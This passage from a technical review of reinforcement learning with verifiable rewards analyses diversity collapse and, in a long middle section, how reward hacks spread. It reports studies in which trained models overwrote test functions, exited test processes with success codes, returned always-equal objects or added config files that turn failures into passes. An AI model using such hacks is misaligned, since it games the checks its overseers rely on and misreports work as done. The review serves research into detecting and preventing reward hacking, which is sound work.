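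A behaviour's absence from a sample is weak evidence that the model has lost it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a school mathematics problem about cookies. The base model solved it by working backwards in 10 of 64 answers, and after reinforcement learning it did so in none of 64. The method had clearly become rarer, but if its probability were still 3%, 14% of 64-answer samples would not include it.

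### When base models overtake trained ones

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions, varying the number of attempts per problem, $k$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when $k$ was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce but does not extend its reasoning beyond the base model's. Rad and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their theory.

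Later measurements show the same crossing. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The table gives pass@k in percent on two benchmarks.

| | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
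| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 46.7 |

The difference at $k=256$ is 16 problems on MATH-500 but only two of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. The loss also came late. On two other benchmarks, pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and the twentieth pass, while average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

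One reply to Yue and colleagues is that training needs to run for longer. Yao and colleagues divide training into two stages. At first the model reinforces good answers that are already common, and the range of problems it can solve may shrink. Once those answers dominate, a better but rarer one that the model happens to sample can displace them. But this second stage happens only if the rare answer receives a higher reward than the common one. Two methods that always succeed receive the same reward, so longer training doesn't help the rarer one.

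Other researchers increase the number of rollouts. Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and continued training it with 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, while further training with 16 rollouts lowered them. This shows that the plateau was not a limit of reinforcement learning, although the higher scores could also have come from finding old solutions more reliably rather than finding new ones.

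Chen and colleagues offer more direct evidence that training can enable a model to solve new problems. They followed problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these changes would occur by chance without any training. If a model has a 0.2% success rate on a problem, there is a 60% chance that 256 attempts produce no correct answer, and then a 40% chance that another 256 produce at least one.

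Another experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so every wrong answer was given a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. In the softmax model, lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of unsampled correct ones, but only by a tiny amount when the correct ones are rare, so much of the gain probably came through shared weights.

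They attribute the overall decline to most updates going to problems the model can already solve. If one rollout in eight is correct and the true success rate is also one in eight, pass@256 is practically 100%, and more training can barely raise it. But a single success can also come from a problem with a much lower success rate. A problem with a rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The model has the most to learn about rare solutions from these few groups.

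Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@$k$ at large $k$. Zhou and Li evaluated successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning stage raised average pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%.

The dispute in 2026 is therefore mostly about which training conditions expand the range of problems a model can solve, and what counts as a new ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model's limit has moved if it solves previously unsolved problems with the same number of samples. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' result is an expansion. A sceptic can reply that the model could already produce the solutions, but with probabilities too low to detect, and no practical number of samples can rule this out. Evidence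 about models' internals is still narrow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training changes the model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which favours Yue and colleagues' view for that one kind of representation.

### Why reach shrinks

Pass@k cannot fall on a prompt trained in isolation with a perfect checker, so its decline suggests that the cause is the weights that prompts share. The model learns habits that raise its success on most prompts and also applies them to prompts where they fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to "boundary" prompts, which the base model rarely solves, and suggests that the model converges on a wrong mode before it has sampled a correct one. In plain GRPO, a group without a correct answer gives no update, so the push towards the wrong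 mode would have to come from training on other prompts.

A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues shows that this loss can occur without competition between correct methods. Each maze had only one accepted path, yet pass@k fell early in training. At the end of the GRPO runs, pass@1 was 65.6% to 75.8%, depending on group size, and pass@256 was only slightly higher, at 67.3% to 76.9%, because the model solved each maze either almost every time or almost never.

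They also varied the group size while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The last column of the table shows how much the negative log-likelihood increased for a fixed set of correct answers that the base model rarely wrote. The higher the figure, the less likely these answers became.

| Rollouts per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Increase for rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
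| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Groups of eight did the most damage, which matches the shape of the formula for active groups that miss a rare mode. Plyusov and colleagues caution that the formula does not predict the exact group size that is worst.

Speed may explain part of the pattern. With groups of two, the policy moves at most half as fast as with very large groups, because so many pairs earn equal rewards. In Chen and colleagues' run, pass@1 levelled off long before pass@256 stopped falling, which suggests that a slower run should keep a higher pass@256. Plyusov and colleagues' control supports this, since lowering the learning rate for groups of eight raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2% without reducing pass@1. Speed does not explain the recovery at 16 and 32 rollouts,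 but weaker drift would produce it.

### Losing methods while pass@k holds

The number of methods a model uses can shrink even when pass@k does not. Zhou and Li compared two base models with versions trained by SimpleRL, a published reinforcement-learning recipe. Average pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed at 77.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The share of answers with a distinct sequence of calculations nearly halved for both models.

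Pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. If $P$ is that total and $q_c$ is method $c$'s share of it, the expected number of different correct methods among $k$ answers is

$$\sum_c \Big[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\Big]$$

Suppose a model goes from 50% correct, with its correct answers split 60/40 between two methods, to 90% correct with a 99/1 split. Pass@8 stays above 99%, while the expected number of distinct correct methods among eight answers falls from 1.77 to 1.07. This count also rises with accuracy, so it can increase even when the correct answers become less diverse. If a model goes from 10% correct with four equally common methods to 90% correct with an 80/20 split between two, the count rises from 0.73 to 1.80.

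For this reason d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure the probability that two correct answers use different modes, which is 1 minus the concentration. Their October 2026 study introduces ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program both checks an answer and identifies its mode, so no second model has to judge whether two solutions differ. The tasks fall into five kinds:

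- colouring a graph so that connected points differ, with 4 to 12 valid colourings per problem;
- Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target;
- writing a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, with 229 valid sets of results on average;
- solving an equation by choosing operations from a menu;
- choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits.

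The experiments used three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each run trained one model on 384 problems from one task. Each update used 16 rollouts for one problem, and a run made eight passes through the problems, for 3,072 updates. Each combination of model and task was run with five random seeds, and the models were tested on 128 other problems per task.

Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the average number of correct modes beyond the first in eight answers fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the two larger ones. Pass@8 did not consistently fall. The probability that two correct answers differ fell by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51–65% in the others, so changing accuracy alone does not explain the loss. By the end of every Dr. GRPO run on the Python task, the smallest model gave the same answer each time it saw a given problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups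 contained both right and wrong answers, which left it almost nothing to learn from.

The measurements come from problems outside the training set, so drift in those problems' own groups cannot have caused the loss. The models had learned a general preference and applied it to the new problems. Drift could still have shaped that preference, and more strongly than in most runs, because each update used a single problem. The measures count modes but don't show whether the mode that was most common at the start became dominant, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from selection for that mode.

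The same study tested seven commercial models without training them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 of the harder graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Choosing evenly among the valid colourings would have given about 19%. The training of these models is not public, so the result does not show that group-relative training made their answers so narrow.

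### Replay

The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose is to save rare solutions when they appear. The first time a correct mode turns up for a training problem, their method stores one example of it, up to 16 modes per problem. It then continues to train the model on the stored examples, giving every mode the same weight. For a problem $x$ with a set $\mathcal{B}$ of stored examples $e_c$, the added loss is

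$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{B}} \frac{\log\pi_\theta(e_c\mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

where $|e_c|$ is the length of the example in tokens. In the softmax model, this pushes the logit of a stored mode $b$ in proportion to $1/|\mathcal{B}| - \pi_b$. As the mode becomes rare, the push approaches a positive constant, whereas the expected push from fresh rollouts approaches zero. They prove that under the mean flow, with a fixed set of examples and a constant replay weight, no stored mode's probability can fall below some positive floor.

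Depending on the model, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised pass@8 by 28 to 44 percentage points and added 0.13 to 0.29 to the probability that two correct answers differ. In the smallest model, ordinary training still did worse than replay when given 50% more rollouts, whether the extra rollouts went into more passes or into groups of 24. Storing only one mode per problem produced 58% of the gain in diversity, which means that much of the benefit comes from retaining a success. Weighting the stored modes by how often the model found them preserved fewer modes than weighting them equally, at about the same accuracy.

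The gains in accuracy are large partly because ordinary training had stalled. With the smallest model, only 1.5% to 36% of Dr. GRPO's groups gave any training signal, depending on the task, and replay supplied a signal when a group gave none. Replay raised the share of correct training rollouts by only 1.4 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written programming problems.

Replay also helped on ordinary mathematics, where the checker tests only the final answer and all correct derivations count as one mode. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7%, and replay brought it back to 85.0%. Replay preserved the model's ability to solve these problems rather than the variety of its methods. In both settings, replay can only preserve solutions that the model has sampled.

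### The opening step

In an August 2026 study, Zhou and Li investigated where in an answer the variety disappears. They used Countdown because a program can list every solution. They grouped the solutions by opening, which is the first number and the operation applied to it. For example, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can open with 4 × or with 5 −. A model may produce no correct solution with a given opening because it never starts that way, or because it does and then makes a mistake.

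They drew 320 answers per problem at each of several checkpoints in two training runs. One was a public GRPO run of a 3-billion-parameter model, tested on 135 problems. The model's results changed between steps 25 and 450 as follows.

| | Step 25 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.121 | 0.429 |
| Pass@256 | 0.750 | 0.621 |
| Share of all solutions found | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Share of possible openings found | 0.932 | 0.571 |

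The other run used proximal policy optimization, and its share of solutions found fell from 0.337 at step 50 to 0.111 at step 275. Among the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, the share fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so the loss did not come only from problems it could no longer solve. There were 33 problems that it could no longer solve, even in 2,048 attempts.

Zhou and Li then measured the probability each model assigned to valid solutions that they supplied. In the GRPO run, log-probability fell by 8.08 nats per token up to the first operation and by only 0.71 nats per token afterwards. Training had made the model much less likely to begin these solutions, but had much less effect on whether it would continue them once begun.

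Zhou and Li also wrote an opening for the model and let it finish. In the run with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the late model completed a solution with a chosen opening 21.2% of the time when they supplied it and 1.8% when they did not. In the GRPO run, the figures were much closer, at 18.8% and 10.4%. The clearest evidence that the PPO model could still use openings it had stopped producing comes from 28 openings that it used at step 50 but not in any of its 320 answers at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied them, it completed a solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50.

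Accuracy does not require this narrowing. Zhou and Li trained a similar model to imitate several solutions to each problem. It found 71% of all solutions, with a pass@1 of 0.333.

Selection, rather than neutral drift, can cause the loss of openings even though all finished solutions earn the same reward. Every token shares the advantage of the whole answer, so an opening's fitness is the success rate of the attempts that begin with it. If a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts that open with 4 × and 30% of those that open with 9 −, selection favours 4 ×. Zhou and Li argue that an opening that does worse than average early in training becomes rare and then gets too few samples to recover.

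Their data only weakly support this. At step 275, the 28 vanished openings led to a solution 13 percentage points less often than those the model still used, but the confidence interval runs from 38 points less often to 13 points more often. A better test would compare success rates at the start of training, before the openings began to disappear.

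## How a reward hack reaches fixation

All solutions that pass earn the same reward, but some ways of attempting a problem pass more often than others. An honest attempt at a hard programming problem may fail nine times out of ten, while a program that makes the test software report success without solving the problem passes almost every time. If we treat such a hack as a type, it is the fittest one in the population.

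### Acceptance rates for each mode

The equation for the wrong-answer mass gives all wrong answers the same pass rate. To describe a hack, we can split them into hacks, which the checker accepts at rate $a_{\text{hack}}$, and ordinary failures, which it accepts at rate $a_{\text{fail}}$. Correct answers pass at rate $a_{\text{honest}}$. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of hacks to correct answers then follows

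$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_{\text{hack}}}{x_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\,(a_{\text{hack}} - a_{\text{honest}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The hack gains on honest work whenever the checker accepts it more often, however rare it is. The share of correct answers follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log x_{\text{honest}} = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\;p\,J$$

The sign of $J$ still shows whether accuracy is rising, but $J$ falls as hacks replace ordinary failures among the wrong answers.

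Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, every hack and no ordinary failures. The table follows a model whose answers are initially 0.1% hacks. Time is in units of $1/\eta$, and the calculation omits GRPO's division by $\sigma$, which would change the speed but not the path.

| Time | Correct | Hack | Other failures | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
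| 8.4 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 62 | 50% | 50% | almost none | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 108 | 1% | 99% | almost none | 1.00 | −0.10 |

For a long time this looks like successful training. Accuracy peaks at 99.5%, and then the hack slowly replaces the correct answers while the average reward keeps rising. Rad and colleagues' conclusion that noise changes only the rate of learning therefore depends on their assumption that errors affect all wrong modes equally. Training with a checker that has $J = 0.90$ can still fail completely if one wrong mode passes more often than the correct ones.

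A large initial lead protects correct answers more under the softmax-gradient flow. From the same starting point, with a single failing mode, the logit of the common correct mode rises much faster than that of the rare hack. The hack shrinks to about three answers in a million before it begins to gain, and no real run would last long enough for it to recover. If correct answers start at 1% and the hack at 5%, as could happen on hard problems, the hack leads from the beginning.

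Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the case where the checker accepts every correct answer and every hack. Let $q$ be the hacks' share of accepted answers, and let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. They prove that under plain gradient steps $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

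With one logit for each of the three types, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so hacks gain only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. The same pull towards the more common mode acts between two correct methods. In a network with shared weights, the first term can be positive. If learning to write programs that run helps hacks more than it helps honest solutions, hacks can grow from any starting share.

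### Arising and surviving while rare

A hack cannot spread unless the model sometimes produces it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a hack gets into the policy. Models received an arithmetic puzzle as two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and could edit both. Only two of the eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to hack.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not started hacking on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. All the models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but several now learned to hack during it. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in 96% of its test answers. When they removed the cheating solutions from this model's fine-tuning data, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

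Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", which ruined two base models. An instruction-tuned model learned as well as it did with an accurate checker, because it never wrote the word during training.

In biology, a useful mutation that arises once usually dies out by chance before it can spread. Motoo Kimura published a formula in 1962 for the probability that a type with starting share $x_0$ eventually reaches fixation. In a population with effective size $N_e$, where the type has a constant advantage $s$ per generation, it is

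$$u(x_0) = \frac{1 - e^{-2N_e s x_0}}{1 - e^{-2N_e s}}$$

For groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, Wright-Fisher noise gives $N_e = 800$. A hack whose advantage exceeds that of competing modes by 1 has $s = 0.1$ per step. The formula gives it a 15% chance of fixation if it starts at 0.1% and an 80% chance if it starts at 1%. A neutral mode that starts at 0.1% has a 0.1% chance. If 64 prompts share the preference and each contributes eight rollouts, $N_e$ is 51,200 and a hack that starts at 0.1% is almost certain to reach fixation.

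Applying the formula to GRPO means assuming that there are only two types, that the hack's advantage stays constant, and that each update is a small replicator step with Wright-Fisher noise. It also means assuming that a hack that disappears can never return, which is not strictly true because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

The assumption about noise fails most clearly when honest attempts always fail. A group without a hack then has only zero rewards and produces no update, while a group containing both hacks and failures makes the hack more likely. In the model with one logit per mode, the hack cannot lose probability, and the only uncertainty is how long it takes to appear in a sample. Chance can eliminate the hack only if some honest answers succeed, because groups with honest successes and no hack usually lower its share.

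Chance should therefore matter most when a hack starts out rare and honest work is sometimes rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten runs collapsed. Most of the false positives were empty answers, and the models settled on them within about 170 steps. The even split fits Kimura's formula if $2N_e s x_0$ is about 0.7. But the runs may also have differed in whether they found the hack in time, and the number of collapses alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

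### How long a takeover takes

The two flows differ most in how long a rare hack needs to spread. Suppose a hack always passes and everything else fails. If its advantage over its rivals stays at 1, the replicator equation takes it from share $x_0$ to one half in

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1-x_0}{x_0} \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{x_0}$$

Under the softmax-gradient flow with a single rival mode, the time is

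$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta}\left[\frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{1-x_0} + 2\log\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2\eta x_0}$$

and with many rare rivals it is about twice as long. Making the hack ten times rarer adds only 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation but multiplies the time by nearly ten under the softmax-gradient flow.

The table gives the times, in units of $1/\eta$, for a hack that starts at 0.1% with a single rival. These are new calculations from the two flows, not published results.

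| | Constant advantage of 1 | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Softmax-gradient flow | 506 | 32 | about 190 |

With a step size of 0.1 and a constant advantage, the hack takes 69 steps in the first row and about 5,060 in the second. GRPO is faster because it divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes a larger advantage. In a very large group, a hack at 0.1% has an advantage of about 32, and the softmax-gradient time grows only as $1/\sqrt{x_0}$. In a group of eight, no answer's advantage can exceed 2.65, so the time again grows roughly as $1/x_0$.

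Step sizes for modes are hard to measure in a real network, so the shape of the curve is a better test than the number of steps. Under the softmax-gradient flow, the hack takes 30 to 38 times as long to grow from 0.1% to 10% as it does from 10% to 90%, depending on whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards applies in groups of eight. Under the replicator equation, the two phases take about equally long. Adam's square-root scaling for rare modes would make the first phase about seven times as long as the second. A long period of slow growth followed by a rapid rise would therefore point to the softmax-gradient flow.

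### Hack frequencies in coding experiments

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, overwrite the function that tested their programs. The models often did so from the first step, but their programs usually failed the replacement tests. These attempts declined over roughly the first ten steps, and the models mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this hack became dominant. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

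Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. Selection is a simpler explanation if a few early rewrites already used print statements. The failing rewrites would then disappear while the successful ones grew from a small share, so the total number of rewrites would fall and then rise. Counting failing and successful rewrites separately, starting at the first step, would test this.

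The takeover also depended on how much reward honest work earned. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, although the smaller one did. In another test, Wu and Tang lowered the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update from 50 to 10, and the takeover came earlier in both models. Both flows predict this, since a hack's growth depends on how far its reward exceeds the average. Under the replicator equation, however, a higher pass rate for honest work would only delay a hack that always passes. The run without a takeover may therefore have been too short, or the honest answers may have benefited from the pull towards the more common mode.

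In *Countdown-Code*, the models that learned to hack after fine-tuning went from almost no hacking to exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and the larger ones approached complete hacking within a few hundred. This looks closer to the replicator equation, or to the square-root scaling, than to a wait 30 times as long as the rise. But Khalifa and colleagues describe the starting rate only as nearly zero, and a hack can spread faster than either flow predicts if shared weights carry it from one problem to the next.

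They also fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. Hacking began earlier with the two larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three mixtures. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% with the 5% mixture, but roughly 45–52% with the other two.

The replicator equation predicts that the hack's final level will depend on its starting level when hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward. In this experiment both passed the same test, so the hack had an advantage only over failed attempts. Once nearly every answer passed, there was little difference in reward for selection to act on. A model that had learned to solve many puzzles by then could keep a mixture of hacks and solutions.

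The sampling method also affects how complete a takeover appears. The 96% for Qwen2.5-7B comes from always choosing the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, which is closer to the distribution that training acts on, the model hacked 85% of the time.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used larger models and several possible hacks. They followed the approach of a November 2025 study by Anthropic of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, which found that training on programming tasks can bring out hacks a model already knows about. Hu and colleagues first trained four models on synthetic documents about the test software and then gave them 500 GRPO steps on hard programming problems. A program could pass without solving the problem in three known ways:

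- end the test process with a success code before it recorded any failure;
- return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer;
- add a configuration file that changed failures to passes in the report.

Hacking emerged in all four models, but the most common hack varied. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the process early, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also ended the process early, but it started later and did so less often. In *Countdown-Code*, too, each of the two models examined in detail had one dominant hack. One model made the test always return true, and the other changed the target number to match a sum it could compute.

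As with correct methods, one hack may win because it was more common at first, because the model writes it more reliably than the others, or by chance.

The table compares these results with those for a checker that accepts approximate answers and for the ordinary test suite discussed below.

| Experiment | At the start | Onset | Final level | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | frequent attempts, mostly failing | about step 25 | 99.9% for one model | same pattern in five runs per model |
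| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | nearly zero | within 100 steps | from nearly zero to 96% | large differences between models |
| Hu and colleagues | known from documents | later in one model | hacks in all four models | different hacks dominate |
| Egashira and colleagues, approximate answers | some accepted errors | most of the rise by step 50 | nearly every wrong answer passes | similar in three runs |
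| Zhang, ordinary test suite | present from the first step | no takeover | flat or declining | five runs in the main experiment |

The 99.9% figure comes from Gupta and Joshi's summary of Wu and Tang's results. Complete takeovers are not unusual in experiments designed to allow them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) reports hacking rates of up to 100% under standard training across three tasks.

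### When a checker's errors don't spread

Ordinary mistakes in a test suite need not behave like these hacks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 Python tasks from a public benchmark. In one set of runs, programs only had to pass the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, while in the other they had to pass a larger set of about 105 per task. The small set's errors were systematic, because a wrong program that passed it once would pass it every time.

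With the small set, rewards were 8.4 percentage points higher, but accuracy on new problems after 400 steps was only 0.2 points lower. The false positive rate fell in one of the three model families and did not grow in the other two. Zhang also found no growth when training continued to twice the original length.

Two features of this experiment would have kept the errors from spreading. A correct program usually passed the same tests, so a wrong one had little or no advantage over it. The wrong programs also had little in common. All 55 in the largest category Zhang examined were different. Training on other tasks does little to reinforce an error that earns reward on only one, whereas ending the test process early works on every task. Larger models or longer runs might still produce a trick that works across tasks, and Zhang does not claim otherwise.

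### Which systematic errors take over

To test what makes an error spread, Egashira and colleagues chose three-word phrases and trained one model per phrase, accepting every answer that contained the chosen phrase. Each phrase initially appeared in 5–15% of the model's answers. For each one, they measured the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the phrase would earn from an accurate checker. It is positive if the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. These four models are typical.

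| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The replicator equation with a fixed acceptance rate for each phrase cannot explain the last row. Answers with "let me verify" always passed, while most others failed at first, so the phrase should have spread. Instead, the model stopped using it and learned almost as well as with an accurate checker. The softmax-gradient flow would explain why starting frequency matters, and hitchhiking why the conditional advantage does.

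Phrases that accompany correct answers do less damage, but they can stop learning early. Once every answer contains the phrase, every group is uniform and training no longer improves the model's arithmetic. The same happened when the checker accepted approximate answers. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy settled well below what it reached with an accurate checker.

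The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The checker then made fewer mistakes and had a higher initial $J$, but training went worse, especially for OLMo 3, perhaps because the one-sided range rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

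They also varied how often the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python". At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and one model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. This agrees with the model of separate acceptance rates, in which a hack that passes less often than correct answers eventually loses to them. Such a hack can still spread at first if most honest attempts fail, as they did here.

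### Selection of the luckiest

A reward hack is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) describes another form, in which selection favours luck. In its evolutionary model, each individual has a genetic value and a visible trait, which is the genetic value plus random noise. Of $N$ individuals, the $K$ with the highest traits reproduce. Each offspring inherits its parent's genetic value, with a small random mutation, but not the noise.

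The parameter $\gamma = \log K/\log N$ measures how many individuals, $K$, can reproduce in a population of $N$. In a population of 100,000, about 316 can reproduce when $\gamma = 0.5$, and only ten when $\gamma = 0.2$. Stricter selection speeds up adaptation until it reaches a threshold that depends on the noise. Beyond that threshold, stricter selection slows adaptation, because the few individuals that reproduce are chosen mostly by luck and the population loses some of its best genetic values.

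Random checker errors also reward wrong answers. If 1% of a model's answers are correct and always pass, and a random 5% of the wrong ones pass, 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers. But those wrong modes will pass only 5% of the time in the next group too, so correct modes still have higher fitness. By contrast, a hack passes because of a property of the mode itself, so later copies of it pass as well.

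The threshold in this model has no exact counterpart in GRPO, which learns from all the rollouts in a mixed group, including those that fail. It more closely resembles the cutoff in methods that score many answers with a noisy judge and train only on the few highest-scoring ones. Keeping a smaller fraction in those methods could select answers with luckier scores without making the model much better.

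## Forces that preserve diversity

Natural populations keep more variety than they would under selection and drift alone. Under negative frequency-dependent selection, a type is fitter when it is rare, for example because parasites adapt to the most common kind of host. Immigration brings in types from another population, and mutation creates new ones. A large population loses neutral types more slowly because drift is weaker, though its size does not add variety.

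Most remedies for GRPO's loss of diversity resemble one of these forces. Larger groups of rollouts correspond to a larger population. They require proportionally more computation, and they weaken drift but not any tendency to favor the most common method. Keeping two methods in balance requires a force that favors each one more strongly as it becomes rarer.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty supplies such a force because it ties the policy to a fixed reference. With coefficient $\beta$, training maximizes

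$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta\sum_i \pi_i\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one mode to another gains nothing, so $r_i - \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every mode. It follows that

$$\pi_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove the same formula for whole answers. The objective has a single peak, and at that peak every mode in the reference still has some probability. Both the replicator equation and the softmax-gradient flow lead there, so the equilibrium is stable.

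Two correct modes earn the same reward, so their ratio at the peak of the KL-penalized objective equals their ratio in the reference policy. Dang and colleagues prove for REINFORCE that if training with a KL penalty converges, the correct modes end in the proportions they started with. The argument requires only that correct modes have equal average advantages, so it also applies wherever GRPO's mean flow reaches an equilibrium. The penalty therefore preserves diversity but cannot increase it. A method that made up 1% of the correct answers before training still makes up 1% of them at equilibrium.

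The penalty also protects wrong answers, because the reference contains those too. The odds of a wrong answer fall by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts out wrong 90% of the time would end up wrong 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 6% with $\beta = 0.2$, and practically never with $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the reward and makes the first two figures lower.)

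A weak penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but it acts slowly. It has no effect at first, because the policy and the reference are identical, so one method can become much more common than another while the model is learning. Suppose two methods were split 60/40 in the reference and have reached 99/1 by the time the errors are gone. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a step size of 0.1, the split would return to 90/10 after about 210 replicator steps or about 3,600 plain gradient steps, the latter being far more than many training runs take.

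The closest biological parallel to the KL penalty is immigration from a large mainland population whose composition never changes. For small departures from the reference, the match is exact under the replicator equation, with $\eta\beta$ as the rate of immigration. The parallel fails for modes that have nearly disappeared. Suppose a mode with a 40% share in the reference has fallen to 0.01%. If immigrants replaced 4% of the population, the mode's share would rise to about 1.6%. Over the same time, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ would raise it only to about 0.014%, because the penalty multiplies the existing share instead of adding to it.

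### Reversing the competition

Rad and colleagues designed G2RPO, short for geometric GRPO, to cancel or reverse the pull towards the leading correct method. It adds a bonus to the advantage of each correct answer:

$$B_j = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{K y_j} - 1\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the share of the correct answers that belong to mode $j$, $K$ is the number of correct modes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is positive for modes with less than an equal share and negative for modes with more, and it averages to zero over the correct answers.

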